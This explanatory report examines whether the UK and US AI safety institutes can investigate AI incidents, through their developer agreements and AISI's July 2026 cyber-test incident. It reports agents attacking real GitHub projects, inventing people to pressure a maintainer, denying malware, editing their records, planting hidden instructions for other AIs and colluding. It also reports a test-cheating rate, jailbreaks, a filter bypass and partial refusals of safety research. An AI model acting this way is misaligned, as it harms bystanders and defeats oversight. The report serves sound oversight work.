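# Government AI safety institutes as investigators of AI incidents

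## What the institutes are and what an incident investigation needs

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their possible dangers. The two leading ones are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both work closely with developers, the companies that build the models.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did, or acted outside the limits people had set for it. In July 2026, for example, several OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from its chair, Chi Onwurah, to the AI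 minister, recounts the event and asks for the government's view of it.

After an event like that, somebody has to find out what happened and why. The institutes are obvious candidates because their staff already know the models and do not sell them. But neither government founded its institute to investigate incidents, and it is unclear how well bodies built for testing can do so.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

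The UK government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, the successor to its Frontier AI Taskforce. Its mission, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The department gave it three initial functions: evaluating advanced models, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers on a voluntary basis. The department also said that AISI would not be a regulator, certify any system as safe, or be responsible for decisions to release a model.

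In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security". In a letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Other programmes would handle bias and freedom of speech. If an AI system wrongly turned people down for loans because of their race, that would therefore be an AI incident, but not one AISI focuses on. Cases where a model does something its makers never intended are a better fit, because Kyle also wrote that the government could not ignore risks arising from the models themselves.

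AISI's official mission is now to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Feryal Clark (2025), then a junior science minister, described it the same way in a written answer to Parliament, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, and added that AISI also develops possible mitigations.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the UK government. *Machinery of Government changes*, a government fact sheet, records that the Prime Minister moved responsibility for AISI there in July 2026, when he redistributed the functions of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government's page for AISI now has the line "AISI is part of the Cabinet Office". AISI's own website is out of date and still describes the institute as part of the science department. The same description appears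 in the footer under a letter from its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), posted on 30 November.

According to its website, AISI has £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), gave the same staff figure in an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, citing "over a hundred exceptional technical experts". Twelve days later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute.

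### The US center

The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month as the British one. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce that develops measurements and technical standards. A year later it began chairing a taskforce on testing models for national security risks, with members from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks among those the taskforce covers. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part in the taskforce.

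Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025 and changed its priorities. It became the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research. Its tasks include writing guidelines on AI security, helping industry develop voluntary standards, and making voluntary agreements with developers, according to SSTI's summary of the Commerce Department's announcement. NIST has since announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

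The center has changed its name again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes much the same role under the new name. The likely reason for the change is an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The center was still called CAISI during that summer's incidents.

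It also had no permanent head. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director stepped in, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). A House committee had meanwhile advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### What counts as an incident investigation

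An incident investigation is an inquiry into what happened in an incident and why. Its purpose is to prevent a repeat, not to assign blame. Several other activities resemble it, and the same people sometimes do more than one.

Incident reporting means telling an authority that an event took place. A report may lead to an investigation, or it may sit in a database without anyone looking into the cause.

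Evaluators test a model before its release to find out what it could do, while an incident investigator wants to know what it did on one occasion, with the tools and permissions it had at the time.

An audit compares a company's conduct with a standard or with the company's own promises. Auditors can do this on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

In enforcement, a regulator or prosecutor decides whether somebody broke a rule and what the penalty should be. Mixing enforcement with investigation makes it harder to find out what went wrong, because an engineer who expects a fine or a lawsuit has good reason to say little about a mistake.

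By these definitions, both institutes are testers. In AISI's founding paper, the science department suggested that evaluations after a model's release might draw on incident reports, and that the institute might help set up a way for academics and the public to report harms. Both ideas are about collecting information, and neither involves working out the cause of a particular event. But the paper doesn't prevent AISI from investigating, because the three functions were only a starting point and the department left the institute free to adjust its activities within its mission.

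Even the supply of information was limited. In March 2026, the science department was asked in a written question how AISI receives systematic information about incidents with autonomous systems in critical national infrastructure. In the reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) pointed to the institute's close collaboration with developers, which "enables information-sharing", but named no reporting channel. In September, Onwurah was still asking what reporting requirements applied to incidents like OpenAI's and whether the minister thought them adequate.

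The US center has addressed incidents through guidance. NIST has announced "Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response" covering the training and evaluation of AI systems. Such guidance is useful to investigators, particularly if it leads companies to keep better records, but it doesn't replace an investigation.

### The evidence and who holds it

An AI investigation draws on at least six kinds of evidence. Most of them sit with the developer.

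| Evidence | What it can show | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts: the full record of a model run, with its messages, reasoning and actions | The order of events, step by step | The developer, or whoever was running the model (a customer, or an institute in its own tests) |
| Chain of thought: the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers | The reasons the model wrote down at each step | The developer; outside users often get only a summary |
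| System logs: automatic records of logins, commands and network traffic | What reached which machine, and when | The operator of the test or product, its cloud provider, and any victim |
| The model itself | Whether the behaviour recurs, and under what conditions | The developer, unless it has published the model |
| Training records: data, reward signals, earlier versions of the model | Where the behaviour came from | The developer |
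| Staff interviews | What people knew, decided and overlooked | The developer's employees, and those of any outside tester |

An investigator needs system logs as well as transcripts, because a transcript contains the model's own account of its actions, which may be wrong. A model can report that it deleted a file when the command failed, and the logs would show the failure. Several organisations may hold the relevant records. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would have had the record of what its agents wrote to one another, while Hugging Face would have had the record of what arrived at its servers. An investigator would need both for a full account.

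Evidence also disappears because companies routinely delete logs after a set period and retire old models. Losing the model is especially damaging because it rules out replay experiments, a method that investigators of crashes and fires don't have. In a replay experiment, the investigator restarts the model from a point in the incident transcript, changes some piece of information, and checks whether the model acts differently. This requires the transcript, the same version of the model, and many repetitions, since a model may respond differently to identical input.

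### Levels of access to the model

If a model has planted malicious code in a stranger's software project, for example, how much an investigator can learn from the model itself depends on what access the developer provides.

With the lowest level of access, an investigator can send the model instructions, let it use tools, and record the result. The investigator can recreate the situation a few hundred times, count the attacks, and vary the instructions to see whether an explicit ban reduces them. These tests show how often the attacks happen and some of the conditions that affect them, but give only indirect clues to why they happen.

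Reading the chain of thought adds the reasons the model wrote down. For example, the model might have written just before the attack that the project was surely fake and that no real person would suffer. Researchers call this kind of stated belief simulation awareness. The statement may not explain the attack, because a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its behaviour and include things that made no difference.

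An investigator with access to the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) and activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs) can check whether the model's written reason helped cause the attacks. Researchers can look there for a pattern associated with treating the surroundings as fake, suppress it, and run the scene again. If the attacks stop, the belief probably contributed to them. If they continue at the same rate, the written reason explains little. The tools are still imperfect, so even a clear result needs some caution.

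The fourth level is training records, which can help explain how the model came to have the tendency. Training may have rewarded it for getting round obstacles by any means available. An outsider might guess this from the model's behaviour, but would need the records to confirm it.

Investigators do not always get these levels of access in this order. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, as NIST noted, so anyone with enough computing power can study the model's internals. They would still need Z.ai's help to see how the company trained it. AISI says it has access to leading models before release and "privileged access" to developers' approaches to development. Developers grant this access voluntarily.

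### Five questions for every case

An investigation's value depends largely on the investigators' expertise, access to evidence, independence, legal power, and freedom to publish.

The institutes look strongest on expertise. Narayan told Parliament that AISI's testing had found many vulnerabilities, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release. People who can do that can presumably design a good replay experiment. It is less clear whether they can also secure evidence or interview a nervous engineer, because testing models gives little practice in either.

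Assessing the investigators' access means asking which of the six kinds of evidence they obtained, at what level and how soon, and who selected it. A complete set of transcripts supports firmer conclusions than twenty that the developer picked.

The most familiar kind of independence is independence from the developer. It can conflict with expertise, because people who understand these models have often worked for the companies that make them. Jade Leung, who helped to establish AISI and served as its chief technology officer, had earlier led the governance team at OpenAI. Leung left the full-time post in September 2026 but stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). An investigation of OpenAI would need a rule for people who used to work there, although having worked there is not evidence of bias.

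An investigator also needs independence from the parts of government that want AI to succeed. The Cabinet Office, which now houses AISI, also leads on the adoption of AI across the civil service. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce and serves as the industry's point of contact. Funding also complicates independence. The British package with the extra £120 million for AISI included a new biosecurity laboratory, which OpenAI and Anthropic are to support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. If an incident happens during an institute's own test, its staff are investigating their own decisions.

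Legal power means statutory powers, which parliament or congress grants by law, such as the power to compel documents or testimony. In the October speech, Narayan presented the factory inspectorate of 1833, which started with four inspectors, as a model of a state building the capability to act. The comparison is a little awkward for AISI, because the inspectors were appointed to enforce an act of parliament, while AISI has over a hundred experts but no statutory powers.

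Freedom to publish matters because other developers can't learn from a report they don't see. It depends on who can delay, cut or block the findings. AISI's founding paper includes a promise to make the institute's work available to the world, on the condition that sharing is safe, secure and appropriate. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a server could help an attacker. The harder cases are findings that would reveal a developer's commercial secrets or embarrass it. An institute that relies on a developer's goodwill for early access to new models has a reason to go easy on that developer in its reports.

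## The testing agreements between the institutes and AI developers

AISI and CAISI can test a developer's unreleased models only because the developer has agreed to let them. Many of the terms of these agreements are not public. The agreements give the institutes a closer view of the models than almost anyone else outside the companies has, which is the main reason to think an institute could investigate an incident.

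### What is public about the terms

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. Each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

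CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, having renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that its staff can see what a model can do when safeguards limit it less or not at all. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. In May 2026, the Commerce Department also removed a section of its website about the new agreements, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

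In Britain, Google DeepMind has let AISI test its models since November 2023, and in December 2025 the company entered into two memoranda. One is a broad agreement with the science department (DSIT) that also covers public services and scientific research, published in full as DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). The other is a research memorandum with AISI itself that provides for shared data and joint publications, according to UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. Isaac and Larter (2025), writing for the company in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, explained that the research includes ways to monitor a model's chain of thought.

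AISI also works with OpenAI and Anthropic on a voluntary basis. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits both companies with giving the institute the in-depth access it needed. Microsoft has an agreement with AISI too, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

The table sets out the terms that the governments and companies have announced.

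| Agreement | Access | Confidentiality | Publication | Duration and withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institute with OpenAI and Anthropic (2024) | Major new models, before and after release | Nothing announced | Nothing announced | Nothing announced |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (2026) | Models before and after release, often with weaker safeguards | Nothing announced | Nothing announced | Nothing announced |
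| DSIT with Google DeepMind (2025) | "Priority technical access" for AISI | Privacy law covers shared data | No clause | 36 months, not legally binding |
| AISI with Google DeepMind, research (2025) | Proprietary models, data and ideas | Nothing announced | Joint reports and papers | Nothing announced |
| AISI with OpenAI and Anthropic | Models, non-public tools, details of safeguards | Nothing announced | Nothing announced | Nothing announced |

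Outsiders can't tell whether a developer may delay or edit an institute's findings, or how much notice it must give before it stops cooperating. The announcements also include no procedure for incidents. CAISI's agreements cover assessment after release, which might include investigating an incident, but nobody has announced that developers must hand over records of what a model did inside a company's network.

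### What the access has yielded

The best-documented American result concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and visits websites for its user. In July 2025 CAISI found two new security flaws in it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the flaws could, in some circumstances, have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites.

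CAISI's team at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI's work was similar to that of an incident investigator, who also works out how several faults add up to a serious failure, but CAISI was looking for a way in rather than reconstructing one that an attacker had already used.

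AISI spent that summer testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policies, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI also turned off the system that would normally ban the testers' accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

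Anthropic gave both institutes similar access. Their testers found that a false note saying a human had already reviewed a request could get the request past Anthropic's filters. They also found a universal jailbreak, a method of defeating a model's safeguards that works for many different forbidden requests. Anthropic responded by redesigning the safeguards instead of fixing only that vulnerability, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

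It is less clear whether the institutes saw any training records. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* includes training data in what the companies shared, but neither company mentioned it in its own detailed list.

More recent findings appear in system cards, documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has the stricter safeguards and is open to the public. AISI's testers needed a few hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting security flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long one. AISI described these as interim results from "a compressed testing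 window", and it was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

AISI also tested Mythos 5 without those safeguards, and the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. In separate tests of whether the model would sabotage AI safety research, AISI found no sabotage when it left the model to work unprompted. Mythos 5 partly refused to help with such research in 7.2% of cases, about half the rate of an earlier model, Mythos Preview.

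OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing, often within hours, and that some worked for long tasks. OpenAI worked to block the ones AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The strongest version of the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed the simulated network attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

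The model also tried to cheat in 12% of AISI's hacking tests. During one impossible task, it used non-sensitive credentials to run code on an outside service and triggered a security alert in AISI's systems. This probably counts as a minor AI incident, because the model seems to have gone beyond the limits of the task.

Transformer pointed out that the Mythos and GPT-5.6 cards list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, which may explain some of the difference. CAISI may also have passed its findings to the companies privately.

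### The case for letting the institutes investigate

Suppose a new OpenAI model breaks into a hospital's servers. AISI's staff might already have spent weeks testing it. They would then know how often it cheats and what its chain of thought normally looks like, so they could tell whether its behaviour at the hospital was unusual. They could also adapt their existing test environments for replay experiments. An outside team would first have to learn how the model normally behaves and build its own environments.

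The institutes can also handle dangerous material. Evidence from the hospital might include unfixed security flaws, which OpenAI would be reluctant to send to a university. OpenAI has already trusted AISI with models that lack some of their guardrails, and CAISI's agreements allow classified testing. Since the developer's engineers and the institute's staff already know each other, an institute could start work within hours, before logs disappear.

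Anthropic found that outside teams uncover more complex vulnerabilities through long collaboration than through a single test, and it was in daily contact with the testers at critical times. OpenAI also concluded that continuing work can go deeper than one-off tests before a release.

This is a strong case for the part of an investigation that deals with the model, but a weaker one for the part that deals with the company. An investigator would also need to know who gave the model its permissions, whether anybody saw a warning, and what the network logs contain. The testing that the companies describe gave the institutes no access to such evidence. An institute could start at once only if the developer agreed that the incident fell within their arrangement.

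### Judging its own earlier test

An institute that tested a model before release may have missed the behaviour that later caused harm. If the same institute investigated the incident, it would have to judge whether its own testing should have found that behaviour.

A month after Anthropic published AISI's finding that Mythos 5 did not sabotage safety research unprompted, the model attacked a real software project during one of AISI's cyber tests. The earlier finding wasn't wrong, because attacking strangers during a hacking exercise is a different behaviour from sabotaging research. But a sceptical investigator would want to know why AISI had tested for one and not the other, and whether the release date had limited its choices, and AISI has an obvious interest in concluding that those choices were reasonable.

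The security alert caused by GPT-5.6 Sol raises a similar problem. If the same model later broke out of another test, somebody would need to find out what AISI and OpenAI had done about the alert, and the findings could embarrass both of them.

Testers can change their minds when an incident shows they were too optimistic. In 2026, after the disclosure of several incidents in cyber evaluations, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, explaining that the incidents had made it less certain. However, adjusting a general risk rating is easier than concluding that a particular colleague overlooked something.

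### Depending on access that a developer can withdraw

Losing access to a developer's next model would make an institute's main job harder, so the institute could have more to lose from a harsh report than from a weak one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models and has begun to investigate incidents, also depends on developers' cooperation.

A developer displeased with an institute could make testing harder without ending the relationship. It could shorten the testing period, stop building special versions of its systems for the testers, or give them a summary instead of the full chain of thought. Access already varies from model to model. AISI could read the full chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol but not of the older OpenAI models it used for comparison, which made some of the comparisons unreliable. OpenAI decided how much access to give, though there is no sign that it had been punishing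 AISI.

Developers have their own reasons to keep the institutes involved. OpenAI wrote that working with them had led to meaningful improvements in its security and that outside analysis builds trust in its systems. Cutting off the people who found the vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent would make its products less secure, and doing so just after a critical report would look bad. These incentives make outright withdrawal fairly unlikely, but they protect less against small reductions in access that outsiders wouldn't notice.

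### Whether the institutes have held back criticism

AISI has published findings unfavorable to developers. It tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5 and reported a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. AISI's experts developed it in six hours, but a configuration problem then stopped them from verifying OpenAI's fix, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. OpenAI still gave AISI early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the findings don't seem to have done much harm to the institute's relationship with the company.

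The 2026 system cards also suggest that AISI speaks fairly freely, even though the developers publish the cards. Anthropic wrote in its summary that breaking its cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Later in the same document, it printed AISI's account, in AISI's words, of a first jailbreak within a few hours. The two statements are compatible, because AISI had not yet managed to get long attacks out of the model reliably, and readers can at least compare them. OpenAI summarised AISI's findings in its card, so the company chose what to emphasise.

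This evidence is limited because jailbreaks are an expected kind of fault, and a developer can say it has fixed them. AISI's published test results contain nothing comparable to a finding that managers ignored a warning, which an incident report might have to include. The results also can't show what AISI left out.

The US center, CAISI, has a worse record. Transformer reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. This is the clearest evidence that an institute has withheld results, and the pressure came from the government rather than a developer.

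Even before that, CAISI published little about American models. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) announced CAISI's work on the security of the two companies' systems but referred readers to the companies' own blog posts for the results. A list of publications on NIST's website in June 2026 includes evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and two joint tests with the British institute from before CAISI got its name, but no reports on models tested under the May agreements. Security may justify withholding some results, especially from classified tests. But an incident investigator that could publish only about foreign companies would be of little use to American ones.

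### What separate teams, published terms and legal access would change

An institute could assign an investigation to staff who had not tested the model and did not report to the head of testing, so that nobody directly judged their own work. But the institute's directors would still be responsible for both teams, and the investigators would know that their colleagues needed access to the developer's next model. Separating the teams would also reduce the institute's head start, because the investigators would have to treat the testers as witnesses instead of working with them. Separation would be particularly hard for CAISI, which has about $15 million in funding this year.

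Publishing the terms of the agreements would also help. The terms could state who sees a draft report, what they may cut and on what grounds, and how a developer can end the arrangement. They could also require the developer to keep the transcripts and the exact version of the model after an incident. Readers could then tell whether a cut was made for security or to protect a company, and they would be more likely to notice if a developer withdrew halfway through an inquiry. Publication would not stop a developer from withdrawing, since a published agreement can still be non-binding, as the DSIT memorandum is.

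Publishing the terms would also do little to counter an institute's interest in defending its earlier tests. Publishing the test plans and results would help more, because others could then check what the institute had looked for and what it knew.

A legal right of access would deal with the threat of withdrawal most directly. It would have to cover logs, training records and staff as well as the models to be useful after an incident. It would not make an institute a fairer judge of its own tests. It also would not have prevented the halt to CAISI's publications, because the institute already had the results and its own government stopped it from releasing them.

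Giving the institutes compulsory powers could also make their testing worse. Without any legal duty, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institutes unfinished safeguards and internal documents, and OpenAI built special configurations for AISI. A company that knew its testers could later use compulsory powers against it might hand over only what the law required and have lawyers vet every exchange. That is one reason to consider giving the powers to a body that does no testing.

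## How the UK institute investigated an incident in its own testing

During an AISI test in July 2026, AI agents attacked people who were not involved in it. AISI had designed the test, decided what the agents could access and switched off some of their safeguards. Its staff then had to find out what had gone wrong, including their own mistakes.

### What the agents did

In the test, AISI asked each agent to attack a simulated computer network, called a cyber range, and find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff ran seven models a total of 122 times on two ranges to compare a new range with an existing one. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. With the developers' permission, AISI had switched off the models' cyber classifiers, which are filters that normally block dangerous hacking activity.

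Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the same count for Mythos 5. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 runs, but about nine runs per model is too few to show that they never would.

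In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent found a public software project on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and tried to get malicious code into it. This is called a supply-chain attack, because the code could then spread to everyone who uses the software. The agent seems to have mistaken the project for part of the exercise, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report that the programmer Willison (2026) described on his blog.

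The agent invented people to vouch for the code and pressed one of the project's maintainers to accept it. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent messages to real people and tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems to follow.

Some agents helped each other. One left public messages on GitHub for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. One agent also wrote rules for the others and asked them to share any solutions, according to *AI Security Incident Case*, an account by the security company NSFOCUS. This makes the figure of 10 runs in 122 harder to interpret, because the agents' decisions to break out of the task were not all independent.

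### From the alert to the public report

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code it had submitted. AISI declared a security incident, and within an hour of the alert it had stopped all related tests and isolated the machines involved.

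Later that day, AISI disabled all users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber security, according to Out-Law, a legal news service.

The alert came late, although AISI reacted to it quickly. The first unsanctioned actions were on 25 July, and the technical report's timeline of the supply-chain attack covers 34.5 hours. The monitoring detected unusual traffic rather than the attack itself, so the agent might have continued for longer if it had never used Tor.

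Over the following hours and days, AISI reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans of the transcripts and expert reading. The runs contained more than 212,000 messages, according to NSFOCUS. The alert had led staff to only one run, and the review found nine more.

AISI had run the test itself, so it already held the transcripts and the logs of its own systems, an advantage it would lack in most investigations.

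Before publishing anything, AISI notified GitHub, which confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. The two organisations removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had interacted with. AISI also contacted others who were affected. On 4 August, a week after the alert, it published a summary and a longer technical report.

A week is very fast for a public report on a security incident, and the speed let other testers check their own systems while the problem was fresh. But AISI published before it understood the agent's behaviour. It couldn't yet say when the agent had understood that its targets were real, and described the evidence as mixed. Its researchers later ran replay experiments on that question, which AISI published in October.

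### The faults AISI found in itself

AISI attributed the incident partly to the agents' persistence and partly to its own choices. The table lists four faults AISI admitted and the changes it announced in response.

| Fault | Effect | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet access in cyber tests | Agents could reach real people and organisations | Finer network controls, with internet access only where staff can justify it |
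| No live monitoring of the tests | AISI noticed the activity only after the fact, through general security monitoring | Monitoring that can flag or block an action as it happens |
| Misconfigured tasks | Some agents wrongly believed that the task had no permitted solution | Extra checks that the intended route leads to a solution |
| A risk judgement that AISI did not revisit in time | AISI still treated open access as acceptable although the models had become more capable | Test designs that assume a model may go beyond its task |

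The misconfigured tasks explain only part of what happened, because some agents behaved the same way when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid manipulating people. It said such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend.

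AISI said it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it had the means to prevent this incident. It had exempted its hacking tests because restricting internet access makes them less realistic, even though an agent that acted outside the test could do particularly serious damage there. AISI could have allowed the downloads without allowing all other internet traffic.

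There had been warning signs too. On 21 July, a week before the alert, AISI reported in a post that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol had also set off a security alert at AISI while being tested for its system card. AISI's summary of the incident mentions neither. It would be unfair to say AISI should have predicted all of this, since cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking a stranger. But an outside investigator would probably have asked who saw those results and whether anyone had suggested restricting internet access because of them.

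### The pause and the return to testing

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests. Several AISI teams worked on the changes with support from the NCSC. AISI described the changes as the first phase of the work and resumed most of its testing that week.

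Each week without the riskiest tests made AISI less useful to the government and to developers, who kept releasing models during the two-month pause, including Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models on 22 September. AISI did continue some work in simulations. On 28 September it reported that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

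That gave AISI a reason to restart early. There is no sign that it did, and it made the three promised changes before resuming. Still, AISI decided when its own tests were safe enough to resume, and it described the NCSC's role as support. An investigator with no tests to run would have found it easier to recommend a longer pause.

### Reactions from outside

Much of the press coverage was about the models. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported AISI's admission that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, but the article's subheading was about Anthropic and OpenAI models that "went rogue". CyberScoop compared the incident with earlier ones at the two companies and repeated AISI's point that this time no model had escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment that isolates a test from other systems.

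AISI was right about that, but it isn't much of a defence, because AISI had given the agents internet access and they didn't need to break out to reach the public. Willison made this criticism the day after the report came out. He was surprised that AISI had run the agents without network sandboxing, and he found it "entirely unsurprising" that they attacked real targets when the safety filters were off as well.

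Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, was more sympathetic to AISI. In *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), he said he was harder on the companies than on independent evaluators, and argued that the companies should do more of this testing themselves. But he said everyone who does this work needs to understand that the models are "relentlessly proactive".

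The government doesn't seem to have lost confidence in AISI. In October, Narayan, the AI minister, wanted more action on unauthorised activity by AI agents, according to *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026). The Treasury also announced more money for the institute that autumn.

The Commons science committee's September letter concerned OpenAI's incident, and Parliament does not appear to have held an inquiry into AISI's own. This is a gap, because the committee is one of the few bodies outside the government that could have questioned AISI's directors in public.

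### AISI as the judge of its own conduct

The best evidence of AISI's honesty is that it published findings that made it look bad. It wrote of the decision to allow internet access that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough", though many readers would have believed it if it had blamed only Anthropic's model. It also acknowledged that in several cases the attack had nearly worked, and that people's vigilance had stopped it rather than any technical barrier.

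But AISI also chose which questions to pursue further. Six of its researchers spent part of the autumn on its largest follow-up, a study of the model. The resulting paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), covers only the role of alignment. AISI (2026) described this work as an additional dimension of its response, alongside the security improvements.

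AISI does not seem to have published a similar study of its own decisions. Its summary leaves out who approved open internet access, when anyone last reviewed it, and whether any staff objected. A report that avoids blame can leave out names, but it should still include this history. Other institutes and companies run similar tests, and they would learn more if AISI explained why nobody reconsidered the decision.

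In places, the summary also reads like a defence of the institute. AISI wrote that this was the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover, "surfacing it in a controlled evaluation". The test was less controlled than that suggests, because agents could contact anyone on the internet and nobody was watching live. AISI also emphasised, correctly, that it had found the problem through its own procedures, though the procedure was a general security monitor that happened to detect Tor.

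AISI's assessment of the damage also deserves some scrutiny. It found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances. According to the diagram in its technical report, a suspicious user ran the malicious code in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access.

*Incident 1633* in the public AI Incident Database lists software developers and open-source maintainers among those allegedly harmed. The difference may be mostly about what counts as harm. A maintainer who deals with a series of invented people has lost time, and may trust real volunteers less afterwards, even if no computer was damaged. AISI had an interest in defining harm narrowly, and its summary includes no account from the maintainer.

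### Working with the developers

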